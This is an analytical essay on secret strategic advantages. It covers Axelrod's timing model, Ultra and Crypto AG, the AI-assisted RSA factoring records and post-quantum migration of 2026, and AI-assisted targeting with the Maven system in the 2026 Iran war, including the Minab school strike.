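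Every use of a broken code may alert the victim. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated this as a general problem about when to spend a secret advantage, whether a cracked code, a spy or a new weapon. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks. They defined two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the secret survives a year in which its holder uses it, and persistence, *P*, is the chance that it survives a year in which the holder does not. The holder sets a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. If this happens with probability *p* and brings an average gain *G*, and the holder values next year's gains at a fraction *w* of this year's, the secret is worth

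*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose the stakes each year are set by rolling a die, with *w* at 0.9 and *P* at 0.8. If using the secret adds no risk, so that *S* is also 0.8, the holder should use it every year, and it is worth 12.5. If *S* is only 0.1, the holder should save it for a three or higher, and its value drops to 4.3. In international politics, though, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and *S* is still 0.1, the holder should wait for a 16 or a 32.

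Wartime commanders faced this choice constantly. Goodman observes that the British could not steer around every submarine without making it obvious that they were reading the messages. In the Mediterranean, they sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a supply ship before attacking it, so that the crew would blame the aircraft. In the model's terms, this raised *S*. In a well-known story, Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to protect Ultra, but Axelrod notes that historians dispute it.

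Saving a secret for later is also risky. The German navy added the fourth rotor in 1942 without knowing that Bletchley was reading its messages, so the blackout might still have happened if the British had been more cautious.

Crypto AG's customers show that suspicion alone may not end the advantage. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War, but the company sent an adviser who blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina went on buying. In 1986 President Reagan described Libyan messages in such detail that Iran, which used the same supplier, grew worried. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. At least six countries then cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed its purchases almost at once. When the CIA history surfaced, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that people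 had long known about the rigged machines and that only the documents were new (Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*). A government will replace the machines in all its embassies only if it is fairly sure of the problem and has something better to switch to.

Protecting the source may also have required moral compromises. Documents at the National Security Archive show that South American dictatorships used Crypto AG machines in Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents. Miller asks whether the United States sometimes chose not to expose atrocities in order to keep its access, a question the CIA history largely avoids.

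Secrecy makes the balance of power harder to judge. Anyone comparing Britain and Germany in 1941 could have counted their ships and submarines but would not have known about Ultra, and even the first histories of the war left it out. The same could happen today if a state secretly broke a common cipher, whereas public demonstrations of AI-assisted factoring give everyone a reason to adopt new encryption. Codebreaking is also a poor basis for threats, because a government that boasts of reading its rival's messages will soon have fewer of them to read. The United States could at least allude to its atomic bomb, as Byrnes did when he joked to Molotov about having one in his pocket.

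### Knowing a plan and stopping it

In May 1941 the British had full details of the German plan to attack Crete well in advance. They still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses on the Germans. At the end of that year they were still reading messages about Rommel's supply ships, but the decrypts lost their value because German air power had neutralised Malta, their base for attacking the ships. After Malta recovered, the British sank 45 percent of the cargo sent to Rommel in October 1942. They then beat him at Alamein with about five times as many tanks and aircraft, an advantage that Hinsley considers more important to the result than the decrypts.

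Codebreaking mattered most when the two sides were closely matched. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander in Egypt, believed that Rommel would have reached Cairo in the summer of 1942 if not for British codebreaking, and Hinsley agrees. Ferris doubts that Britain could have won the Falklands War without GCHQ, which told commanders within hours what orders Argentine forces had received. Britain still had to send a fleet 8,000 miles to make use of the information.

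Decrypts would be most dangerous to a nuclear power if they revealed where its weapons were. U-boats were vulnerable this way because their captains had to keep reporting by radio. A modern missile submarine receives orders but avoids transmitting, so a rival that had broken its code would usually have no message that revealed its position.

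## Factoring RSA keys with AI in 2026

Much of the internet relies on RSA, a form of public-key cryptography that fails if someone can factor the number in a public key (find the primes that multiply to give it). A state that could factor large numbers quickly wouldn't need to capture code books, as the British did to read Enigma, or buy the company that made the cipher machines, as the CIA did. In 2026 engineers working with AI agents factored larger RSA numbers than anyone had publicly factored before, but the keys in ordinary use are still far too large to factor.

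### RSA in small numbers

RSA takes its name from Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who introduced it in 1977. Suppose a bank picks the primes 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and a second number, 3. A customer who wants to send the bank the message 4 raises it to the power of 3, divides the result, 64, by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power of its secret number, 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which is the message.

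The bank worked out the 7 from its primes, 3 and 11. It subtracted 1 from each and multiplied the results, 2 × 10, to get 20. Then it looked for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the published 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. An eavesdropper who sees 33, 3 and 31 can do the same calculation only after factoring 33 into 3 × 11. That takes a second, but a typical key today is 2048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits.

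The bank can also sign messages with its secret number, 7. To sign the message 4, it raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 16, along with the message. Anyone can raise 16 to the power of 3, divide by 33 and get the remainder 4, which shows that the signer knew the secret number.

An attacker who factors a key can therefore read whatever people encrypted with it, including messages recorded years earlier, and can sign as its owner. The attacker could pose as the bank's website, or send out a malicious software update that computers would install as genuine. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* lists online banking, website certificates and software updates among the things a general break would expose. On the modern web, reading old traffic is harder than signing as the owner, because many sites now use RSA only to prove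 who they are. They agree on an encryption key by another method, so factoring a site's RSA key would not unlock its past conversations.

### The records of September 2026

The recent records all come from the number field sieve, the fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. It works by finding two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For 33, the numbers 7 and 4 work, because 49 and 16 both leave 16. The difference between the squares is (7 − 4) × (7 + 4), or 3 × 11, which gives the factors. Nobody can find such a pair directly for a number with hundreds of digits, so computers first collect billions of partial matches, a stage called sieving. They then solve an enormous system of equations to combine some of these matches into a pair of squares.

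In 1991 the three inventors' company published a list of challenge numbers to factor. *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus* reports that a team factored the 768-bit one in December 2009. By 2020 the record was 829 bits. According to Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), that factorisation took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years, and was spread across tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

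Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. He used existing open-source software and moved the heaviest work onto graphics chips (GPUs), which are also used to run AI. Cognition's Devin agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, helped him write and speed up the code, tune its settings and organise the computation. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports a total of about 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving. Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000. The main computation took two weeks.

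Sixteen days after Lu, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from the company's AI model, Claude. It took him about ten days. He used up to 2,048 high-end chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026).

The public record rose by 61 bits between 2009 and 2020, and by 67 bits in September 2026 alone. Neither engineer had a new algorithm, so this was less of a leap in codebreaking than it looks. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, said he expected the 862-bit number to cost about three times as much as the 829-bit one and considered it "certainly feasible". The agents contributed engineering, and Lu estimated that his version cut the cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best public software. Specialists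 with enough time and chips could probably have done the same work earlier, and an intelligence agency with both may already have done it.

### Two weaknesses in 1024-bit keys

RSA keys of 1024 bits were once standard and are still used in some old equipment. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two ways to attack these keys with less computation.

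Software normally adds fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it, which makes forgery harder. In September, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria showed how to forge signatures on unpadded RSA without factoring the key. The forger first needs temporary access to a device that will apply the secret key to a vast number of inputs. For a 1024-bit key, the forgery took about 1,380 core-years, while factoring the key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The researchers wrote their code by hand and used no GPUs. One of them, Nadia Heninger, said AI and GPUs would almost certainly make the attack cheaper.

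DeepMind's agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, then showed that padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the data being signed. They improved on the best earlier attack on such 1024-bit signatures by a factor of 1,600. They also found a way to factor many keys at once with less computation. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, says that this reduces the average computation for each further 1024-bit key by a factor of 30. A spy agency would care more about this than about any single record, because it would want the keys of many targets.

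Neither of DeepMind's results threatens keys of 2048 bits or more, though the September forgery weakens them, but only where software omits the padding. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* puts the work for a 2048-bit key at 2⁹⁰ steps, down from 2¹¹². That is still more than 30 million times the work of the 1024-bit forgery, and the attacker would have to send the target device so many requests that a well-run service would probably notice and block them.

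### Why longer keys favour the defender

The cost of the number field sieve grows roughly as

*C* = exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)],

where *n* is the number to factor, ln is the natural logarithm and exp means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. For an 896-bit number the power is 56.7, for 1024 bits it is 60.1, and for 2048 bits it is 81.0. Going from 896 to 1024 bits adds 3.4 to the power, and *e* to the power of 3.4 is 30, so the cost rises 30-fold. Going from 1024 to 2048 bits adds 20.9, which multiplies the cost by about a billion.

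| Key length (bits) | Cost relative to 896 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 0.15 | Public record, 2020 |
| 862 | 0.4 | Public record, 3 September 2026 |
| 896 | 1 | Public record, 19 September 2026 |
| 1024 | 30 | Obsolete, but still in some old equipment |
| 2048 | 35 billion | Common today |
| 4096 | 3 × 10²² | In use for some long-lived keys |

These ratios are rough because the formula leaves out a term that shrinks as the numbers grow and doesn't account for memory, which becomes a serious problem for very large keys. The formula still agrees fairly well with Thomé, since it estimates that factoring the 862-bit number takes 2.6 times as much computation as factoring the 829-bit one.

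Running Weis's 2,048 chips for ten days would use at most about 20,000 GPU-days. A 1024-bit key would then need about 600,000 GPU-days, or around $50 million at the prices Lu used. Many governments and the larger AI companies could afford that. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. Factoring one 2048-bit key would take all of them together more than 300,000 years.

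Better engineering does not close this gap. A tenfold saving like Lu's adds fewer than 100 bits to the length of key an attacker can factor at current sizes, and it would take more than ten such savings in a row to make a 2048-bit key as easy to factor as Weis's number. The defender has an advantage seen in few military contests. Doubling a key from 1024 to 2048 bits makes factoring a billion times slower for the attacker but signing only about eight times slower for the owner, a negligible delay on a modern computer.

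### What could upset the arithmetic

All this assumes that attackers have no factoring method faster than the number field sieve, and nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. Factoring belongs to NP, a large class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Whether a computer can also solve all of these problems quickly is an open question, known as P versus NP. If it can, then a fast factoring method exists. One might exist even if it can't, because factoring could be easier than the hardest problems in the class.

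Mathematicians say a method works "quickly" if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but such a method can still be too slow to use. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a hypothetical method that takes *n*¹⁰ steps for a key of *n* bits. Finding it would be a historic discovery, but the method would need about 1.3 × 10³³ steps for a 2048-bit key, which would take 41 million years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second.

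In November 2026, Google published a paper from Cogentic, its system of AI agents, reporting a better guarantee on how long factoring takes than the one from 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the new guarantee has the same general form as the running-time formula for the number field sieve. However, the constant at the front is 105 instead of about 1.9. Taken at face value for a 2048-bit key, the guarantee allows more steps than trying every possible factor in turn, so it interests mathematicians but is of no use to codebreakers. The next discovery might be useful to them, since nothing in mathematics rules out a method that is both new and practical.

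The threat that governments have prepared for is a large quantum computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let such a machine factor large numbers far faster than any ordinary computer. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2048-bit key in under a week (Jacobs, *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*). The machines that existed at the time had at most a few thousand qubits, and a large enough one still doesn't exist. But the estimate had been 20 million qubits a few years earlier, and it fell without any new hardware. AI might lower it further by improving the algorithms.

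### Replacing RSA before it fails

Spies can prepare for such a machine now by recording encrypted traffic and storing it until they can read it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. An agency that keeps using RSA until 2035, and needs its last messages to stay secret for 25 years, is betting that nobody will be able to factor its keys before 2060. Waiting does not work for forgery, because a machine built in 2040 could not sign a false order in 2026.

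The remedy is post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Most of the new standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which it is very hard to find certain short distances. The US standards body, NIST, announced a competition for new algorithms in 2015, long before anyone had a machine that could break RSA, and published the first standards in 2024.

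Moving everyone onto the new standards takes longer. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. AFCEA, a defence communications association, gives the deadline for critical systems as the end of 2030. British and European timelines also run to 2035, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Surfaces 2,000 New Vulnerabilities Highlighting Quantum Threat*. Google's target for itself is 2029.

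Browsers and large web companies were the first to adopt post-quantum cryptography. In October 2025 the network company Cloudflare said that more than half of the human web traffic it handled already had post-quantum protection against harvesting. Signatures lag well behind, and websites still prove their identity almost entirely with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, both older methods that a quantum computer would break. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move at once, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

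AI's most interesting codebreaking so far has targeted the new standards. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, had halved the effective key size of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. Halving a 128-bit key size would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. No real system depended on HAWK. On 30 November Anthropic announced a method for attacking lattices with a quantum computer, and said this had reduced its long-term confidence in two of the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic and independent cryptographers agreed that the method posed no practical threat to current systems.

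Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said that if lattice methods proved insecure there would be "no obvious replacement", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That may be too gloomy, because NIST has standardised a signature scheme that doesn't use lattices and in 2025 chose a backup encryption scheme that doesn't either. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is more optimistic. He thinks AI has become good at codebreaking at about the best possible time, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway and it is better to find the bad ones before billions of devices depend on them. His argument holds as long as the people who find the weaknesses publish them and AI doesn't undermine every candidate.

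### Secrets that encryption cannot protect

AI could also expose secrets without breaking any codes, by inferring political decisions or rediscovering the science behind a weapon. Pruet and colleagues ask whether this will shorten the time states can keep secrets. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years, and details of nuclear weapon designs indefinitely. In 2022, the Department of Energy alone had 128 guides to what it must classify. The people who wrote those rules had spies, leaks and human scientists in mind. A document classified today for 50 years will also have to stay secret despite the better models built by 2076, so Pruet and colleagues think that testing past models is not enough.

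A rival could factor the keys in a small data centre and nobody outside would see anything unusual, so the victim may never find out. AI might therefore make it harder both to keep secrets and to see what an opponent has learned.

Better encryption does not stop a rival from using AI to infer a secret or rediscover it. Inference is less certain than rediscovery. When Bletchley decrypted an order to Rommel, British commanders had the text of the order, whereas a model's estimate of what a cabinet decided is only a probability, and its user must decide how much to risk on it. Rediscovery is more worrying because a scientist can test a rediscovered technique in a laboratory and know that it works. A government also cannot make a law of physics secret again the way it can replace a broken cipher. So far the evidence that AI could rediscover secrets comes from mathematics and computing, where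 it has found results that human experts had missed. Designing a weapon also takes experiments and materials, which slow a rival down even when the idea is no longer secret.

### Whether a secret breakthrough could be decisive

If one state found a practical way to factor 2048-bit RSA keys and kept it secret, it could read stored messages whose senders had relied on RSA, and forge signatures. This ability would be enormously valuable, at first probably more so than Crypto AG's rigged machines, because the state would not need to persuade anyone to buy one.

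Many defences would still work if RSA were broken. Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides hold the same secret key, do not depend on factoring. AES, the most common of them, would stay safe unless its users had exchanged the key using RSA. Anthropic's July results included a better attack on a weakened version of AES, but it did not affect the full cipher. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different mathematical problem and might survive, and systems that had already moved to post-quantum methods would too. A forged update cannot reach an isolated network unless somebody carries it in. Armed forces can deliver symmetric keys by courier, so a state that broke RSA could not count on reading or stopping the orders to a missile submarine, and would not have removed its rival's second-strike capability.

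The holder would also have to choose between reading encrypted messages and forging signatures. Reading leaves no trace, so a cautious state could do it for years. Investigators can find any forged certificate or update, and one discovery might lead the victims to abandon RSA. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, this low stealth favours saving forgery for a war. But the secret also has falling persistence, because each system that moves to post-quantum encryption makes it less valuable, whether or not anyone suspects a break. A state that waited until 2035 might find little left to attack, which gives it a reason to act early.

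A large web company could probably replace its RSA keys within days or weeks, since the new software already exists. Repairs would take years for industrial controllers, smart cards and satellites that have RSA built into parts nobody can update remotely. The US National Academies expect the full transition to require replacing a vast amount of software and some hardware. Computers check a repair's signature before installing it, so if the attacker can forge signatures, the owner has to find another way to show that the repair is genuine. The first few weeks would be the worst, because a state that had prepared thousands of forgeries could use them all at once, perhaps at the start of a war. Attackers who break in through software flaws could do similar damage without factoring anything.

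Such a discovery would be hard to keep secret for long. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. It was false, and the real result was Anthropic's work on lattices. Still, Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim within a day of Elon Musk repeating it, and 21 leading cryptographers had just formed a group to advise on how to disclose a break. Crypto AG's customers were slower to respond to suspicion, partly because they had nothing better to switch to. Governments now have post-quantum standards, and a strong enough rumour could make them switch faster. Rivals might also rediscover the method with their own AI, or steal it. A factoring algorithm could fit on a few pages, which would make it easier to steal than the bulky files of a large AI model.

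Even so, the public might not hear of a break. Analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis found it ominous that OpenAI's recent mathematical results included nothing on cryptography, and said they could only guess what the laboratories were holding back. That absence is weak evidence of a secret break, but a laboratory could withhold one. In March 2026 Google published new estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve keys, but withheld the method. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* describes how Google backed the estimates with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a result is correct without revealing how to get it. A government would not have to publish either the estimates or the proof.

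A secret break of RSA alone would therefore fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. It would resemble Ultra, with the added chance of one large act of sabotage. A general method that defeated RSA, elliptic curves, lattices and AES together would be far more serious, because there would be no better standard to adopt. States could still fall back on the one-time pad, a random key, as long as the message, that both sides use once and destroy. No mathematical advance could break it. Washington and Moscow protected their hotline this way in 1963, and their embassies delivered the key tapes by hand. One-time pads would be enough for orders to a nuclear force, but a bank could not use them to serve millions of customers.

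## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, using AI software called the Maven Smart System to help choose them. In early December, Iran still had its enriched uranium, and ships were still coming under attack in the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry oil out of the Persian Gulf.

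### From a satellite image to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project first but left in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on a single map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, uses a version that drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications.

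Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher beside a road. A computer-vision model, trained on labelled pictures of military equipment, recognises the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The launcher then appears on a map with other intelligence the United States has collected about the place, such as radio signals. Schools, hospitals and other off-limits places appear in blue, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

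An officer who wants to attack the launcher gets a ranked list of aircraft and other weapons that could do it, with each one's distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer picks one, gives the order on the same screen and watches the result. Before Maven, people moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it.

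Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has been replacing after a dispute over how it could use the model. The model answers questions in ordinary English, suggests courses of action and searches thousands of detections for patterns over time, but it does not look for launchers in photographs. It can also list targets such as radar stations and rank them by importance, as Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. After an attack it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

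A commander still decides whether to strike, but people do less of the work leading up to that decision. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says people used to act at six points between spotting a target and hitting it. When she studied the system in 2023 and 2024, computers were taking over at three of them, and at one a person only supervised. Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could mean much less than officials' frequent promise that a human will always be "in the loop". Manson also told GZERO Media (2026) about an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

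### Capacity and actual pace

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, told Manson that daily capacity was under 100 targets before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with language models. Manson describes these as targets the system could process. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* treats them as targets that American forces hit, which must be wrong, because the United States has never reported hitting anything like 5,000 targets in a day.

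The table's averages for later periods come from the running totals in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and its later editions. CENTCOM rounded the totals, so the averages are approximate.

| | Targets a day |
|---|---|
| Capacity before Maven | Under 100 |
| Capacity with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Capacity with language models added | 5,000 |
| Strikes on day 1 | Over 1,000 |
| Strikes on days 2–13 | About 420 |
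| Strikes on days 14–29 | About 310 |
| Strikes on days 30–38 | About 220 |

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which is probably too high. The US military said it used roughly twice as much firepower on the first day in Iran as on the first day of the 2003 war. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, an estimate of the Iran war's early costs, reports that American forces used about 1.5 munitions per target in the first month of the 2003 war and little more than one in Iran. If firepower means the number of weapons, American forces hit somewhat more than 300 targets on the first day in 2003, and the increase was closer to threefold.

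Even so, the pace was high by past standards. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), from a group that monitors civilian harm, found that before October 2023 air forces rarely reported hitting more than 250 targets in a day. Israel has since exceeded that pace. It reported 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of its bombing of Gaza, or about 480 a day, more than the United States averaged in Iran. When it attacked the armed group Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024, it reported 1,600 targets on the first day, but only 280 on a day later that week. Israel was also using AI in both campaigns, and it borders both Gaza and Lebanon, so its aircraft had only short distances to fly.

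### What limits a campaign when analysis is fast

At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have processed all 13,000 in under three days. The campaign took 38 days, so something other than analysis slowed American forces for most of it.

At first, the supply of missiles probably limited the pace of strikes. While Iran's air defences were working, American forces relied on long-range weapons such as the Tomahawk and the JASSM, a cruise missile that aircraft launch from a safe distance. Each costs around $3.5 million. The United States had about 3,500 JASSMs, according to CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*. If it had used one on every target, they would have lasted three and a half days at the first day's pace, and less than a day at 5,000 targets a day. Factories could not build missiles fast enough to make up the difference. The Army's newest long-range missile, the PrSM, entered production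 in 2022, and the Army had received 60, with 70 more due in the 2026 financial year.

The United States and its partners also had to shoot down Iranian missiles and drones to protect the bases their aircraft flew from. They used over 5,000 munitions of all kinds in the first 96 hours. FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) lists air-defence interceptors among the weapons that were being used up fastest and that industry could not quickly replace. A guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI put the total at 11,294 munitions by day 16, at a cost of about $26 billion.

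The number of flights also limited how many targets could be hit. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) counts 10,200 flights over the 38 days, or about 270 a day and 1.3 targets per flight. CENTCOM's count of flights is somewhat higher. At 1.3 targets per flight, hitting 5,000 targets a day would take nearly 4,000 flights a day. Even more would be needed in practice, because missiles from ships and ground launchers hit some of the 13,000 targets. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimates that the pace slowed to 300 to 500 targets a day after day 10, and attributes this partly to aircraft needing maintenance and crews needing rest.

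The same analysis suggests that CENTCOM was also running out of targets. It had spent years building the list it used on the first day. To add a target, somebody has to identify it, verify it and plan the attack. AI can help with all three steps, and Israel has used it that way. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that before October 2023 the Israeli air force ran out of valuable targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day, and that an AI system called Habsora (the Gospel) then let it keep finding more. But commanders presumably attack the most important targets first, so the ten-thousandth is likely to be worth much less than the tenth.

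### What AI added to air superiority

Nobody has published an estimate of how the campaign would have gone without Maven. Manson says the 1,000 targets on the first day were not necessarily due to AI.

The American campaign's results clearly depended in large part on air superiority, the ability to fly over enemy territory at little risk. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said strikes had destroyed around 80 percent of Iran's air defences. Between the seventh and tenth days, American aircraft took advantage of this to fly close to their targets and drop ordinary bombs fitted with guidance kits. These bombs cost less than $100,000 each, so 35 of them cost less than one $3.5 million missile. By the end of March, even the B-52, a large bomber from the 1950s, was flying over Iranian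 territory. The United States won air superiority over Iraq in 1991 and 2003 without Maven, and it could surely have done the same over Iran.

AI probably helped most with targets that moved or turned up unexpectedly. There were more than 4,000 of these, according to LatestLY's *Over 13,000 Targets Struck in Operation Epic Fury*. If staff need three hours to plan an attack, a launcher that drives away after one hour will escape. The head of the geospatial agency told a conference in 2025 that in one exercise Maven cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). Even if American forces would have missed all 4,000 of the moving or unexpected targets without AI, which is very unlikely, they could still have hit the other 9,000 or so.

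For fixed sites, AI mainly saved staff and time. In the exercises, the 20 people with Maven did about as well as the 2,000 in 2003, so the United States could presumably have planned most of the same attacks with a much larger staff and more time. Saving time mattered because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But without air superiority, the United States would have had too few missiles to hit its long list of targets, even with Maven.

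### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iran puts the number of children at 168. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry anonymously described the causes of the strike to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carries their account.

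The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. The outdated entry went into Maven, which listed the site as a recommended target for the first day.

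People had fewer chances than usual to catch the mistake. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and staff spent minutes on target-list work that had taken hours in earlier wars. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that check for civilians near targets by about 90 percent. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one, and none of these teams reviewed the school.

Whether AI was to blame is disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also calls it a human error, because people had failed to update the old data. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying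 data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and has reportedly caught some anomalies.

These accounts can be reconciled. Nothing public suggests that an AI mistook the school for a base in a photograph or decided to attack it. A slower staff using the same database might have hit it too, but would have had more time to look at a recent image and might not have assumed that the software had already checked the target. A faster force also makes more of these mistakes each day. If one database entry in a hundred is out of date, a force hitting 1,000 targets a day will attack about ten wrong places.

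In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

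### What the strikes bought

General Caine gave the campaign three military objectives: to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. Trump also promised to keep Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon. When Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April, the White House said that the United States had achieved and exceeded its military objectives. The ceasefire terms included reopening the Strait of Hormuz.

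On 17 June Trump signed a 60-day framework agreement with Iran at Versailles, but the peace held for little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). The agreement expired on 17 August with no permanent deal. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that by the end of August the United States was turning from bombing to economic pressure, and its navy was blockading Iran's ports. In November the Republicans lost the midterms, partly because of the war, and Trump called the war "effectively over". According to The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?*, American forces had bombed the Iranian island of Qeshm several times in the preceding days.

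On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement. Three days later Iran's top security official said the strait would remain closed until all seven of Iran's conditions were met, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The strait is not completely closed, since the US Navy escorts tankers through, but the escorts are expensive and the attacks continue.

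| American aim | What the White House said in April | Situation by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy missiles and drones | Most missiles, launchers and long-range drones destroyed | Iranian launches had risen again in late November |
| Destroy the navy | 150 warships, every submarine and 97 percent of naval mines destroyed | At least 17 attacks on ships in November |
| Destroy the defence industry | Over 85 percent destroyed | No comparable public count |
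| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Nuclear sites "obliterated" in an earlier campaign | Enriched uranium still in Iran, which refuses to give it up |

The White House had strong reason to make the damage sound as great as possible, but even if its figures are accurate, they are consistent with Iran's later pressure on shipping. A country can frighten shipowners without a navy by hitting a tanker now and then, which takes only a few mines, drones or missiles. Iran could not win in the air, so it targeted shipping, where the number of targets the United States could process in a day mattered much less. This countermeasure was cheap and required no AI.

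Iran could still kill American soldiers. On 1 March an undetected drone hit a command post in Kuwait and killed six. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that calls the opening Iranian barrage the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War.

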